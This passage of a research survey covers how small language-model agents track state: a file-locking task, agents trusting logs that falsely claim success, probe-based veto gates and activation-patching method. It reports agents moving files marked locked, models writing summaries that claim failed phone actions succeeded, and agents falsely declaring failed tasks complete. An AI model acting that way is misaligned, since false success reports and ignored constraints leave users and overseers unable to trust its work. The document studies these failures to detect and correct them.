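Most of the improvement came from reasoning at the current step. Qwen3-8B's rate of full success rose from 44% to about 75%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 35% to between 53% and 65%, so the improvement didn't come from avoiding the task. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in a longer version with 16 turns and seven toggles, where it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

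When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were at files whose last written value was "locked" and which nothing had toggled since, so outdated values don't explain most of these violations. In the other experiment, the model answered questions about such unchanged locks almost perfectly. The researchers didn't ask about the lock at the moment of each violation, and the model might sometimes have answered wrongly. Still, the result suggests that the agent often had the right information available and moved the file anyway.

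### Notes that go out of date

Keeping notes helps an agent that doesn't reason. In 400 saved decisions, it reduced violations from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's violations fell partly because it moved fewer files of any kind.

A note can become wrong as soon as the background job changes the file. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 situations per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They compared the agent's next command with and without a new announcement that the job had toggled the file, which would mean the file was now locked and moving it was a violation. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file.

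| Before the command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, toggled | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, toggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning | Commands and notes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning | Commands | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning | Commands and notes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly responded to the toggle, and the outdated note raised its unsafe moves from 10 to 31. Qwen3.5-9B responded somewhat more, and its notes did not cause a similar increase. With reasoning, both models responded much more, though Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file 21 times. Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file instead.

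In all 21 of those cases, the same file had also changed earlier in the episode, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning ended with the conclusion that the file was unlocked. The model may have mistaken the new announcement for the old one. To test this, the researchers labelled each announcement with the command it followed, without adding any lock values. In a new comparison, the labels reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, or to either model when it didn't reason.

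### A correct state table is not enough

If the agent's only problem is working out the state, an accurate table of the locks should solve it. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied what came just before the command. They inserted nothing, a row of dots as long as the model's reasoning, reasoning the model had written in another episode, a correct table of every file's lock and location, or the model's own reasoning for that prompt. Each entry gives the number of violations out of all attempts to move or delete a file in /logs.

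| Inserted text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The table lowered the rate of violations per attempted move, but both models attempted more than twice as many moves. Qwen3-8B therefore committed more violations in total, often by moving a file that the table listed as locked. It also checked files only 18 times, instead of 155.

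This comparison favours reasoning in one respect, because the table supplies only the state, while the model's reasoning usually ends with a decision about what to do. Letting the model reason after reading the table would show how much of the benefit comes from working out the state and how much from choosing an action. The retained notes give a hint. For Qwen3.5-9B, keeping only sentences that stated a lock value left 24 violations in 400 decisions, while keeping only those that combined a lock value with an action left eight. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 14 and nine, too close to show a difference between the two kinds of sentence.

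### Swapping the reasoning

In another test, each pair of histories differed only in whether a file started out locked or unlocked, and nothing later changed or mentioned the lock. Neither model ever moved the locked file when using the reasoning it had written for that history. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version instead, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the reasoning was kept the same, switching the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

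The two models differed more when the file had been toggled once.

| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, locked file moved | Qwen3-8B, unlocked file moved | Qwen3.5-9B, locked file moved | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked file moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

There were 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked, as if relying on its opening value. Reasoning corrected this for Qwen3-8B, and swapping the reasoning reversed its choices. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mostly stopped the unsafe moves without increasing the correct ones, so swapping it could change little.

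The last-value rule predicts this pattern of errors from the text alone. To show that activations explain such mistakes better, a probe would have to predict wrong-file moves more accurately than a rule that assumes the agent ignores toggles.

The swaps replace the plan as well as the lock value, so they don't show that the agent relies on the lock value in its reasoning. When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the lock, using the pairs without a toggle, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In one of these edits, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the instruction not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. The action seems to follow the written plan, as it mostly did in the key-and-door grid.

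### Where the answer and the action get their information

Mouseli and Moayedi used activation patching, on runs without reasoning, to test whether the agent's answer and its action depend on the same information. They gave the model the same history twice, followed once by the question about the lock and once by the prompt for a command. They then copied activations from the version where the file was locked into the version where it was unlocked, one layer and one group of tokens at a time.

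Copying the history tokens after the word that differed recovered up to 0.57 of the effect on the action in Qwen3-8B and 0.39 in Qwen3.5-9B. Copying the same tokens in the middle layers recovered at most 0.19 and 0.06 of the effect on the answer, while copying the question tokens recovered up to 0.72 and 0.75. The pattern was similar after a toggle, in pairs where both the answer and the action followed the outdated value.

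Some of this difference comes from the design. The question adds 38 tokens, including the file's name and a query about its lock, so the model can gather the fact at those tokens. The command prompt adds only a few tokens and doesn't include the file's name. The two outputs could use different tokens and still depend on the same original fact.

A narrower edit gives better evidence that the model uses different representations for the action and the answer. At the last token before the command, the researchers patched only the component along one direction. Patching along the direction estimated from differences in the action recovered most of the full effect on the action, but patching along directions estimated from the answer recovered at most 0.02 of it.

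A probe can predict an answer accurately even though changing the activations along its direction barely affects that answer. At the last token of the question, a logistic probe for the lock had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in Qwen3-8B's later layers, but patching along its direction recovered at most 0.02 of the change in the answer. Patching along the average difference between activations in the locked and unlocked versions recovered about as much as replacing the whole vector. A logistic probe uses whatever best separates its training examples, which may include signals that the later layers don't use. The researchers also added probe directions to the activations at this token, but none of the 36 settings they tried changed the answer about one file without also shifting the answers about the others.

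### Small models and a complete history

Both models are small and come from the same developer. Reasoning reduced violations at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the reduction was smallest at 14 billion, at 11.5 percentage points. Frontier models would probably make few mistakes with three toggles, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that they have trouble with longer sequences of the same kind of update. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models it tested did well when updates replaced the old value. When updates depended on the old value, as toggles do, the models became much worse as the number of updates grew.

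The state of the file system is also unusually easy to reconstruct, because the system reports every toggle and the full history stays in the transcript. If a program dropped or summarised old observations, the agent's notes might be the only remaining record, and keeping them could matter much more. The selected notes were correct when the agent wrote them, whereas agents in real applications sometimes record successes that never happened. If a file changed without being reported, neither a replay nor a probe could detect the change, because the activations the probe reads come from the same text.

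## When the state log and the environment disagree: phones, household tasks and web shopping

In the file-locking task, notes went out of date because a background job changed the files. A log entry can also be wrong from the start if it records success for an action that had no effect. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, tested what models do when the log records success but the latest observation shows failure. Across three environments, the models continued as if the step had worked in 53% to 100% of these cases. Linear probes on the same models' activations separated failed steps from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 1.00. But in two of the three environments, a classifier that counts words matched the probes.

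### Decision models

The study tested *decision models*, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text. Each request contains a description of the situation, a question and a list of options. The model processes the request in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and returns a probability for each option.

The best-known decision model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave it 10,938 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. It answered 78.4% correctly, close to the 80.4% of the best model that reasoned before answering, and did best when the input contained the evidence it needed. But when Jev chose an agent's actions in simulated customer-service tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks, mainly because small errors accumulated over many turns.

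Unlike a full reasoning agent, a decision model can't work through a problem in writing or propose an option that isn't on the list, and it usually does only part of an agent's work. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes a phone agent in which one model picks individual actions and another reasons about the whole task. The agent completed 96.3% of tasks with both models and 16.7% without the reasoning model. In the file-locking task, reasoning before each command prevented most violations, so an agent that reasons may not make the same errors as a decision model.

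Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested Jev and seven open decision models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. They could probe only the open models because TypeSafe AI doesn't release Jev's weights.

The wording and layout of a request can greatly affect a model's answer. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one version of Jev answered 860 of 1,700 questions correctly, but got 239 of those wrong in at least one of seven other orderings of the same options.

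### Actions that fail without an error

In this study, a *silent failure* is an action that has no effect, although the log may suggest that it worked. (Other work, such as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), uses the term for a whole run that misses its goal without an error.) Such failures are easy to miss on phones because Android's report that a tap succeeded means only that the system accepted the tap (*Coati*, 2026).

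Some agents try to keep failures out of their logs. The web agent in *WebChallenger* (2026) writes each log entry after the action and leaves out actions that raised an error. But a click that runs without an error and changes nothing would presumably still be logged as a click.

Language models also write false entries themselves. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the screens before and after each of 200 phone actions that had changed nothing, with a standard prompt that tells the model to be critical. In 78 cases (39%), the model's summary reported success. The same model judged which summaries reported success, and nobody checked its judgments by hand.

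Agents also often report success at the end of a failed run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed runs in simulated customer service. The agent claimed to have completed the task in 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result. These figures don't show whether a false log entry led to the false report, because an agent may also report success without having tried the action.

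### Five versions of the Wi-Fi example

In one of the study's examples, an agent has to turn on a phone's Wi-Fi. Its log contains the entry "tapped 'Wi-Fi toggle'" and a note that the agent completed the task, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is off. The decision model gives a probability of 0.65 to "stop", an action that would end the task with Wi-Fi still off.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made five versions of each case to find out what drives such decisions. The table shows the five versions of the Wi-Fi example. Only the 0.65 probability comes from the study, and the others are invented to show the calculation.

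| Version | Action in the log | Claim of success | Screen | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | yes | no | Wi-Fi on | 0.40 |
| Worked, with claim | yes | yes | Wi-Fi on | 0.68 |
| Not tried | no | no | Wi-Fi off | 0.05 |
| Failed | yes | no | Wi-Fi off | 0.30 |
| Failed, with claim | yes | yes | Wi-Fi off | 0.65 |

Three differences in log-probability measure the effect of each part of the input:

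- observation effect = ln p(worked) − ln p(failed) = ln(0.40 / 0.30) ≈ 0.29
- logged-action effect = ln p(failed) − ln p(not tried) = ln(0.30 / 0.05) ≈ 1.79
- claim effect = ln p(failed, with claim) − ln p(failed) = ln(0.65 / 0.30) ≈ 0.77

An effect of 0.69 means the probability doubles. In this example, the tap's log entry multiplies the probability of stopping by six, although the screen hasn't changed. Seeing that Wi-Fi is actually on multiplies it by only 1.33.

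The researchers built 1,235 such sets:

- On phones, they used recorded screens from 245 Android apps. The screen after the final action shows success, and the screen before it stands in for failure. The decision is whether to declare the task complete.
- In ALFWorld, the household simulation, a failed command gets the reply "Nothing happens." The decision is whether to move on to the next command.
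- In WebShop, the agent has to select options such as a size before buying a product. After a failure, the clicks are in the log but the page shows the options unselected. The decision is whether to buy.

Every case appears with both outcomes, so a probe can't score well by detecting task difficulty. This removes the main problem with probes that predict whether a run will succeed.

### What changes the decision

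The second column of the table shows how often each model stopped, moved on or made a purchase after a failed step that was reported as successful. The other columns show the average effects.

| Environment and model | Wrong decisions | Observation | Logged action | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, decider-4b | 95% | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Phones, Kev-4B | 96% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Phones, decider-12b | 84% | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
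| Phones, Jev | 88% | 0.61 | 2.31 | 0.95 |
| ALFWorld, decider-4b | 90% | 1.19 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| ALFWorld, Kev-4B | 80% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| ALFWorld, decider-12b | 97% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| ALFWorld, Jev | 95% | 0.98 | 4.41 | 1.16 |
| WebShop, decider-4b | 100% | 0.02 | 3.71 | 0.07 |
| WebShop, Kev-4B | 53% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| WebShop, decider-12b | 99% | −0.09 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| WebShop, Jev | 99% | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0.57 |

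In every row, either the logged action or the claim had a larger effect than the observation. The wrong decisions are more direct evidence than the effect sizes, because the log-probability scale limits how large some effects can be. If the logged clicks have already raised the probability of buying to 0.98, seeing the options selected can add at most ln(1 / 0.98), or about 0.02, to the log-probability. The 0.98 is still an error, because the model reached it while the page showed the options unselected.

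The ALFWorld claims test whether a model follows a written plan, as well as whether it trusts the log. The researchers inserted a thought stating that the agent had completed one command and now needed to carry out a specific next one. They counted that next command as the wrong choice, so a model could choose it just by following the plan. In the file-locking task, too, actions mostly followed the written plan. This problem matters most for Kev-4B, where the claim was the only part of the log with a larger effect than the observation.

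The phone results also hold when Qwen3.5-9B wrote the summaries. When the summary of a failed action falsely reported success, decider-4b declared the task complete in 77% of cases, Kev-4B in 94% and Jev in 80%. With accurate summaries, the rates were 26%, 48% and 27%.

Training for decisions doesn't seem to be the original cause. Qwen3.5-4B, the base model for the two 4B models, already responded more to the claim (0.51) than to the screen (0.02). Kev-9B, tested only on phones, was a partial exception. The screen affected it more than either part of the log did, but it still stopped after 65% of the failures with a claim.

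### What the probes found in each environment

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the position where the model gives its answer, to predict whether the last step had worked. They tested the probes on new apps, tasks or shopping goals. The table covers only cases with a claim of success, in which successes and failures differ only in the observation. "Output" is the AUROC of the model's own probability of stopping, moving on or buying.

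| Model | Phones, output | Phones, probe | ALFWorld, output | ALFWorld, probe | WebShop, output | WebShop, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Kev-4B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| decider-12b | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

In both ALFWorld and WebShop, a classifier trained on the input text scored 1.00, as the probes did, because failures always leave the same traces in the text. In ALFWorld, the trace is the phrase "Nothing happens." *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes tool failures that produce an explicit error from those that don't, and these failures are closer to the first kind. The probes' perfect scores therefore show that evidence of the failure is present in the activations but has too little influence on the decision, not that the model has hidden knowledge.

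In ALFWorld, decider-4b's output also reflected the evidence, with an AUROC of 0.96, yet the model made the wrong decision 90% of the time. This is possible because AUROC measures only ranking. A model that gives "move on" a probability of 0.7 after every failure and 0.9 after every success has a perfect AUROC but still moves on every time. Requiring a higher probability before moving on would correct many of decider-4b's errors. In WebShop, the outputs' AUROC was close to chance, so changing the threshold would help little.

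Failure is much harder to detect in the phone tasks, because it depends on whether a long list of screen elements matches the goal. Across all five versions, the probes for these three models scored 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier.

The text classifier saw only the screen, whereas the model also read the goal and the log. When all five versions are included, the log alone helps predict success, because the final action is missing from the log only in the "not tried" version, which is always a failure. A detector that checks whether the log contains the final action would give a 1 to both successful versions and to two of the three failed versions. A success would therefore score higher than a failure in a third of pairs and tie in the rest, for an AUROC of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67. That is higher than the 0.59 baseline and the 0.62 to 0.65 scored by the probes for the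 three smallest models.

The cases with a claim allow a fairer comparison, because the log is the same in both. In these cases, the probes for the three larger models scored 0.74 to 0.79, still well above the score from the screen text alone. The activations probably combine the screen with the goal in a way that a word counter can't. A strong language model that reads the whole request would be a harder baseline to beat. On phones, asking the decision models a second question, whether the goal had been achieved, gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the probes.

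Software outside the model could have detected every failed action in the phone cases by comparing the screens before and after the action. The cases included only final actions that visibly changed the screen, and represented failure with the unchanged earlier screen. *Coati* uses a more flexible check, in which a small model compares the two screens with the expected result. That could also catch a tap that opens the wrong menu, where the screen changes but the step still fails.

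### When the observation and the log reach the decision

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked for the layers where the state log comes to influence the answer. They patched activations between two versions of a case at the answer position, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in log-probability each patch restored.

In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, copying at layer 24 restored 60% of the observation's effect in the phone tasks and 72% in ALFWorld, but only 25% and 21% of the claim's effect. Copying at layer 30 restored 62% and 46% of the claim's effect. In decider-12b, which has 48 layers, copying also restored the observation's effect at earlier layers than the claim's. The table gives the percentage of each effect that copying restored in decider-12b.

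| Environment | Layer | Observation | Logged action | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 32 | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Phones | 42 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| ALFWorld | 32 | 50 | 31 | 22 |
| ALFWorld | 42 | 87 | 74 | 67 |
| WebShop | 32 | 46 | 10 | 22 |
| WebShop | 42 | 88 | 63 | 73 |

These percentages describe the timing of each effect, not its size, so restoring 60% of a small observation effect may barely change the decision. The analysis also included only pairs whose log-probabilities differed by more than 0.2. On phones, decider-4b's average observation effect was 0.05, so the pairs included there were unusually sensitive to the screen.

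The log's influence comes late only at the answer position. When the researchers deleted the log's tokens from layer 12 onwards, decider-4b moved on after 26% of failed steps in ALFWorld instead of 59%. These figures include failures without a claim. Deleting the same tokens from layer 20 onwards changed nothing, probably because information from the log had already spread to later tokens, such as the question and the options, and was still available to the answer position.

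The results are consistent with the model representing the failure but then giving more weight to the log. They don't show that the log erases the evidence. In a separate set of artificial cases, steering the activations at the answer position raised accuracy from 0.48 to at most 0.70 on unfinished tasks with a claim. The probe's accuracy on those tasks was 0.89.

### Using the probe to veto a decision

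When the decision model chooses to stop, move on or buy, a gate called EviGate uses the probe to read a middle layer and estimate the probability that the last step worked. If the estimate is below a threshold, the gate blocks the decision and the agent takes the best remaining option. In the Wi-Fi example, the estimate rounded to 0.00, so the gate would block the decision to stop. The probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so the gate adds at most about 2% to the response time.

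On recorded phone screens, the gate is unreliable. In a set of 1,000 cases, it reduced the share of failed steps that decider-4b accepted from 78% to 25%, but it also blocked 27% of correct completions. Deleting the log from the input was much worse. The model then accepted only 2% of failed steps, but 93% of correct completions no longer went through, because the input didn't show what the model had already done.

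Vetoing a bad decision helps only if the agent then does something better, so the researchers also tested complete agents. In ALFWorld and WebShop, a small language model wrote a short thought before each action and decider-4b chose the action. The researchers made state-changing commands in ALFWorld and option clicks in WebShop fail 30% of the time. The phone agent ran in a text simulator in which the decisive tap failed on 40% of first attempts, and the log falsely reported success after 70% of failures.

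The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Probe fitted on the artificial pairs | not tested | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| Probe fitted on suitable cases | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

For ALFWorld and WebShop, "suitable cases" are at most several hundred states from the same agent's runs on other tasks. For the simulator, they are generated states from other tasks.

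Random vetoes are an important control because an agent might benefit just from hesitating more often. In ALFWorld, random vetoes alone produced most of the improvement. The probe beat them by 3.0 percentage points, or four of 134 tasks (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 7.5). About 80% of the decisions the gate checked followed a real failure, so retrying was usually right regardless of what the probe detected.

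WebShop provides the best evidence that the probe vetoes the right decisions. The probe's vetoes raised the number of successful tasks from 17 to 27 of 200, whereas random vetoes lowered it. With the gate, the agent made 46 purchases instead of 78, but about 59% of them were successful, up from 22%. Many vetoes still didn't lead to a successful purchase, because the agent did something else instead of selecting the missing option.

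The second question worked as well as the probe in the phone simulator and ALFWorld, where failures were easy to see, but in WebShop it did slightly worse than using no veto. Asking it requires an extra model call but no training or access to activations.

The probes fitted on the artificial pairs failed in live use. In WebShop, one vetoed 95% of purchases, and in ALFWorld, one did no better than random vetoes. A live agent writes a thought at every step and visits pages in a different order, so its activations differ from those in the artificial pairs. Similarly, a probe trained on artificial phone screens scored only 0.63 on real ones. A high AUROC on matched cases therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in the agent it is meant for.

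### How often actions fail without interference

Because the failures were injected, it is impossible to tell how much the gate would help in ordinary use. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, ran six language models in ALFWorld without injecting failures. GPT-5.4 mini took the most actions without effect, averaging 2.04 per task, or about 9% of its steps. GPT-6.1 Sol took the fewest, averaging 0.02 per task, or about 0.2% of its steps.

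The cause of failure also differs. An injected failure blocks a command that should have worked, so repeating it will usually succeed. In some unsuccessful runs, GPT-5.4 mini tried to clean an object before reaching a sink, and repeating that command wouldn't help. A gate that responds to every veto with a retry could leave such an agent stuck.

### Fine-tuning the decision model

If the activations contain the evidence, training might teach the model to use it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned decider-4b on the matched cases, using each step's outcome as the label. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions on new apps, tasks and goals when a step had failed despite a claim of success.

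| Training cases | Phones | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 90 | 100 |
| 2,755 phone cases | 47 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,000 from each environment | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,755 phone cases and 1,000 from each of the others | 47 | 0.3 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on phone cases halved the errors on phones but had no effect on household tasks or web shopping. The model seems to have learned what failure looks like on a phone screen rather than a general rule to trust observations over the log. One model improved in all three environments when trained on enough cases from each. The researchers didn't test the fine-tuned models in live agents.

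On phone cases with a claim, the phone-trained model's output had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the probe on the original model. The linear probe therefore missed some of the evidence that the network could extract from the same text.

### Probing other web and computer-use agents

There is still little evidence about how full web agents represent the state of a page. The closest evidence comes from WebShop, but this is a simple text shop, and the probes there read a decision model and detected failures that were obvious in the text. Most other probes of web and computer-use agents in 2026 predict something other than page state.

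In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that didn't exist. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything.

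The probe's label describes the agent's next action, not the contents of the page. A high score could therefore mean that the model has misread the page, that it has settled on a plan the page doesn't support, or that the page is harder to use than others. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, which shows that the direction affects which action the agent chooses. But both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list.

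Another of their experiments supports the idea that agents sometimes rely on their log instead of the page. The researchers added noise to the activations for the action list at steps where the agent had made a valid choice. In about half of those steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could still recover it from its action history. The history was correct in these cases, but if the page had changed, relying on it could lead the agent to an element that is no longer there.

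Researchers have also used probes on computer-use agents to address security problems. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in what the agent sees, and *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses activations to predict and block unauthorised actions. *MIRAGE* (2026) trains a phone agent to form an internal prediction of the next screen, so it doesn't show what an ordinary agent would learn without this training.

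Page state is also harder to define than the state of a text game, because an agent may receive a page both as an image and as a list of elements. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested agents when the two disagreed. One model followed the list in 11% of cases when it had to answer with screen coordinates, and in 98% when it had to name an element by its text. A probe trained on one version of the page could therefore miss the version the agent acts on.

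*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) already provides suitable labels for a better study. Its software controls and can check the state of 31 web services, including email and banking. Leading agents average more than 300 steps per task and struggle mainly with tasks that require them to infer or keep track of hidden state. Researchers could save an open model's activations during these tasks and probe for facts such as whether an email has been sent. The most useful cases would be those where the current page doesn't show the answer and the agent's log records it incorrectly.

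## Testing whether the agent uses the state it represents

A probe could show, for example, that a web agent's activations encode whether it has already sent an email. To find out whether the agent uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its next action changes.

### Setting up a causal test

Suppose an agent has to send a client exactly one copy of a report. In one history, the mail program replies "Message sent." In the other, it replies "Draft saved." The agent then opens another page, so the latest observation no longer shows which of the two happened. A test of whether the agent uses this fact has five steps:

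1. Write two histories that differ only in that reply, which should take up the same number of tokens in both.
2. Run the agent on each history without any edit. It should finish the task in the "sent" history and return to the draft in the other.
3. Run the "draft" history again, but copy in activations from the "sent" run. Begin with every layer at every token from the reply onwards, which is bound to change the action, then narrow the edit to single layers, tokens and directions.
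4. Measure how each edit changes the probability of the next action.
5. Repeat the measurement with control edits that should leave the action alone.

If the agent acts the same way in both histories at step 2, there is no difference in behavior for an edit to reproduce. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) makes this step a separate test, checking whether actions depend on the decisive fact and not on irrelevant cues. That test uses only text and actions, so it can't show where the model represents the fact. In the file-locking study, Mouseli and Moayedi dropped pairs in which the lock barely affected the action. This removed 7 of 127 pairs for Qwen3-8B but 38 of 150 for Qwen3.5-9B, so the second model's patching results exclude about a quarter of the candidate pairs.

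Measuring an action takes care because a command usually spans several tokens. To move a file, for example, the agent writes "mv" and then the file's name. In Qwen3-8B, 27% of the lock's effect was on the probability of "mv" and 73% was on the probability of the file name, so measuring only the first token would have missed most of the effect.

The control edits rule out different mistakes.

| Control edit | What it can reveal |
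|---|---|
| Copy the run's own activations back in | A fault in the editing code |
| Copy from another history in which the email is also unsent | Effects of mixing two texts |
| Add a random direction of the same size | Effects of disturbing the model at all |
| Add the direction for an unrelated fact, such as the inbox's sort order | Effects of any meaningful change |

A patching test in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) shows how much these controls matter. The test used 42 yes-or-no causal questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. Copying in activations from a question the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of the answers (57.1%), while copying them from a random question fixed 13 (31.0%). With only two possible answers, anything that flips a wrong answer corrects it, so more than half of the apparent success may not depend on the content of the question the activations came from.

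For the same reason, Okcu and colleagues count how often an edit changes the agent's move to the intended action separately from how often it changes the move at all. If an edit only randomizes a choice among four directions, about a third of the moves it changes will be in the intended direction by chance.

An edit's success also depends on how strongly the agent already favours one move. In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues inserted text favouring the agent's second choice into its reasoning. The agent switched every time when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A test that uses only close decisions will therefore make an edit look more effective than it generally is.

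### Edits the model would never produce

Replacing part of an activation vector can create a combination of values that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, copying single coordinates eventually does this. Suppose normal vectors have two entries and a length of at most 1. The vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a length of about 0.91, so they are normal. Copying the first entry of the first vector into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), whose length is about 1.27. The model's response to this vector may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

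One check is to measure how far the edited vector a lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

μ is the mean of the unedited activations and Σ is their covariance, so a given shift increases the distance more in directions where activations vary little. The library flags distances above 2 by default, which is far too low for a long vector unless the distance is rescaled. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 entries, a typical unedited vector has a distance of about √4096 = 64. Researchers could set a better cutoff using the distances of unedited activations that they didn't use to estimate μ and Σ.

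An edit along a single direction can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose that later layers ignore the first entry of a vector, which is +1 if the agent has sent the email and −1 if it hasn't. The second entry is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher patches along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2, which separates the two cases perfectly:

- The "sent" run has (1, 0) and the "draft" run has (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0).
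- The part of that difference along u is (1, 1).
- Adding it to the "draft" vector gives (0, 1).

The second entry is now 1, so the action changes, although the model never uses the first entry. Copying the whole vector would give (1, 0) and leave the action unchanged. A narrow edit with a much larger effect than the full one is therefore a warning sign. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common such dormant pathways are. It provides test cases with known misleading interventions, which researchers can use to score methods for detecting them.

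### Facts stored in several places

If a model stores a fact in two places, overwriting only one may change nothing, as may have happened with the single-layer edits in the grid study by Arghal and colleagues. The two separate effects would then add up to zero even if the model uses the fact, so researchers have to patch likely locations together as well as separately.

Later layers can also restore what an edit removed, as they did in Othello, by reading the fact again from earlier tokens. If an edit at one token and one layer doesn't change the action, that shows only that this edit was not enough. To argue that the agent doesn't use a fact at all, a researcher would need to remove it everywhere, so that even a newly trained probe can't recover it. The edit would also have to leave the action the same while changing something else that depends on the fact, such as the answer to a direct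 question.

### World representations that need demonstrations

A model can also represent a state clearly but make little use of it until the prompt changes. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that open models encoded new structures described in their prompts but struggled to use them in simple tasks. The best closed reasoning models they tested were also unreliable at such tasks.

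Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used one of these tasks to find out what makes a model use such a structure. The model reads a list of 48 to 80 fruits produced by a random walk on a grid that the prompt never shows, so adjacent fruits in the list are also neighbours on the grid. It then gets a few examples of moving two places to the right on the grid, such as from "lime" to "fig", and has to apply the same move to another fruit.

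Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each had the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer. They tested three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) on five kinds of grid, with 300 questions for each. The solved problems improved accuracy for every model and grid, though the gains levelled off as more were added. Models from other families also improved, and the solved problems helped even when they used a different kind of grid from the question.

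To measure how well the models represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe that turns each fruit's activations into a point z, usually on a plane. It predicts that fruits u and v are neighbours if their points are close:

p = sigmoid(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

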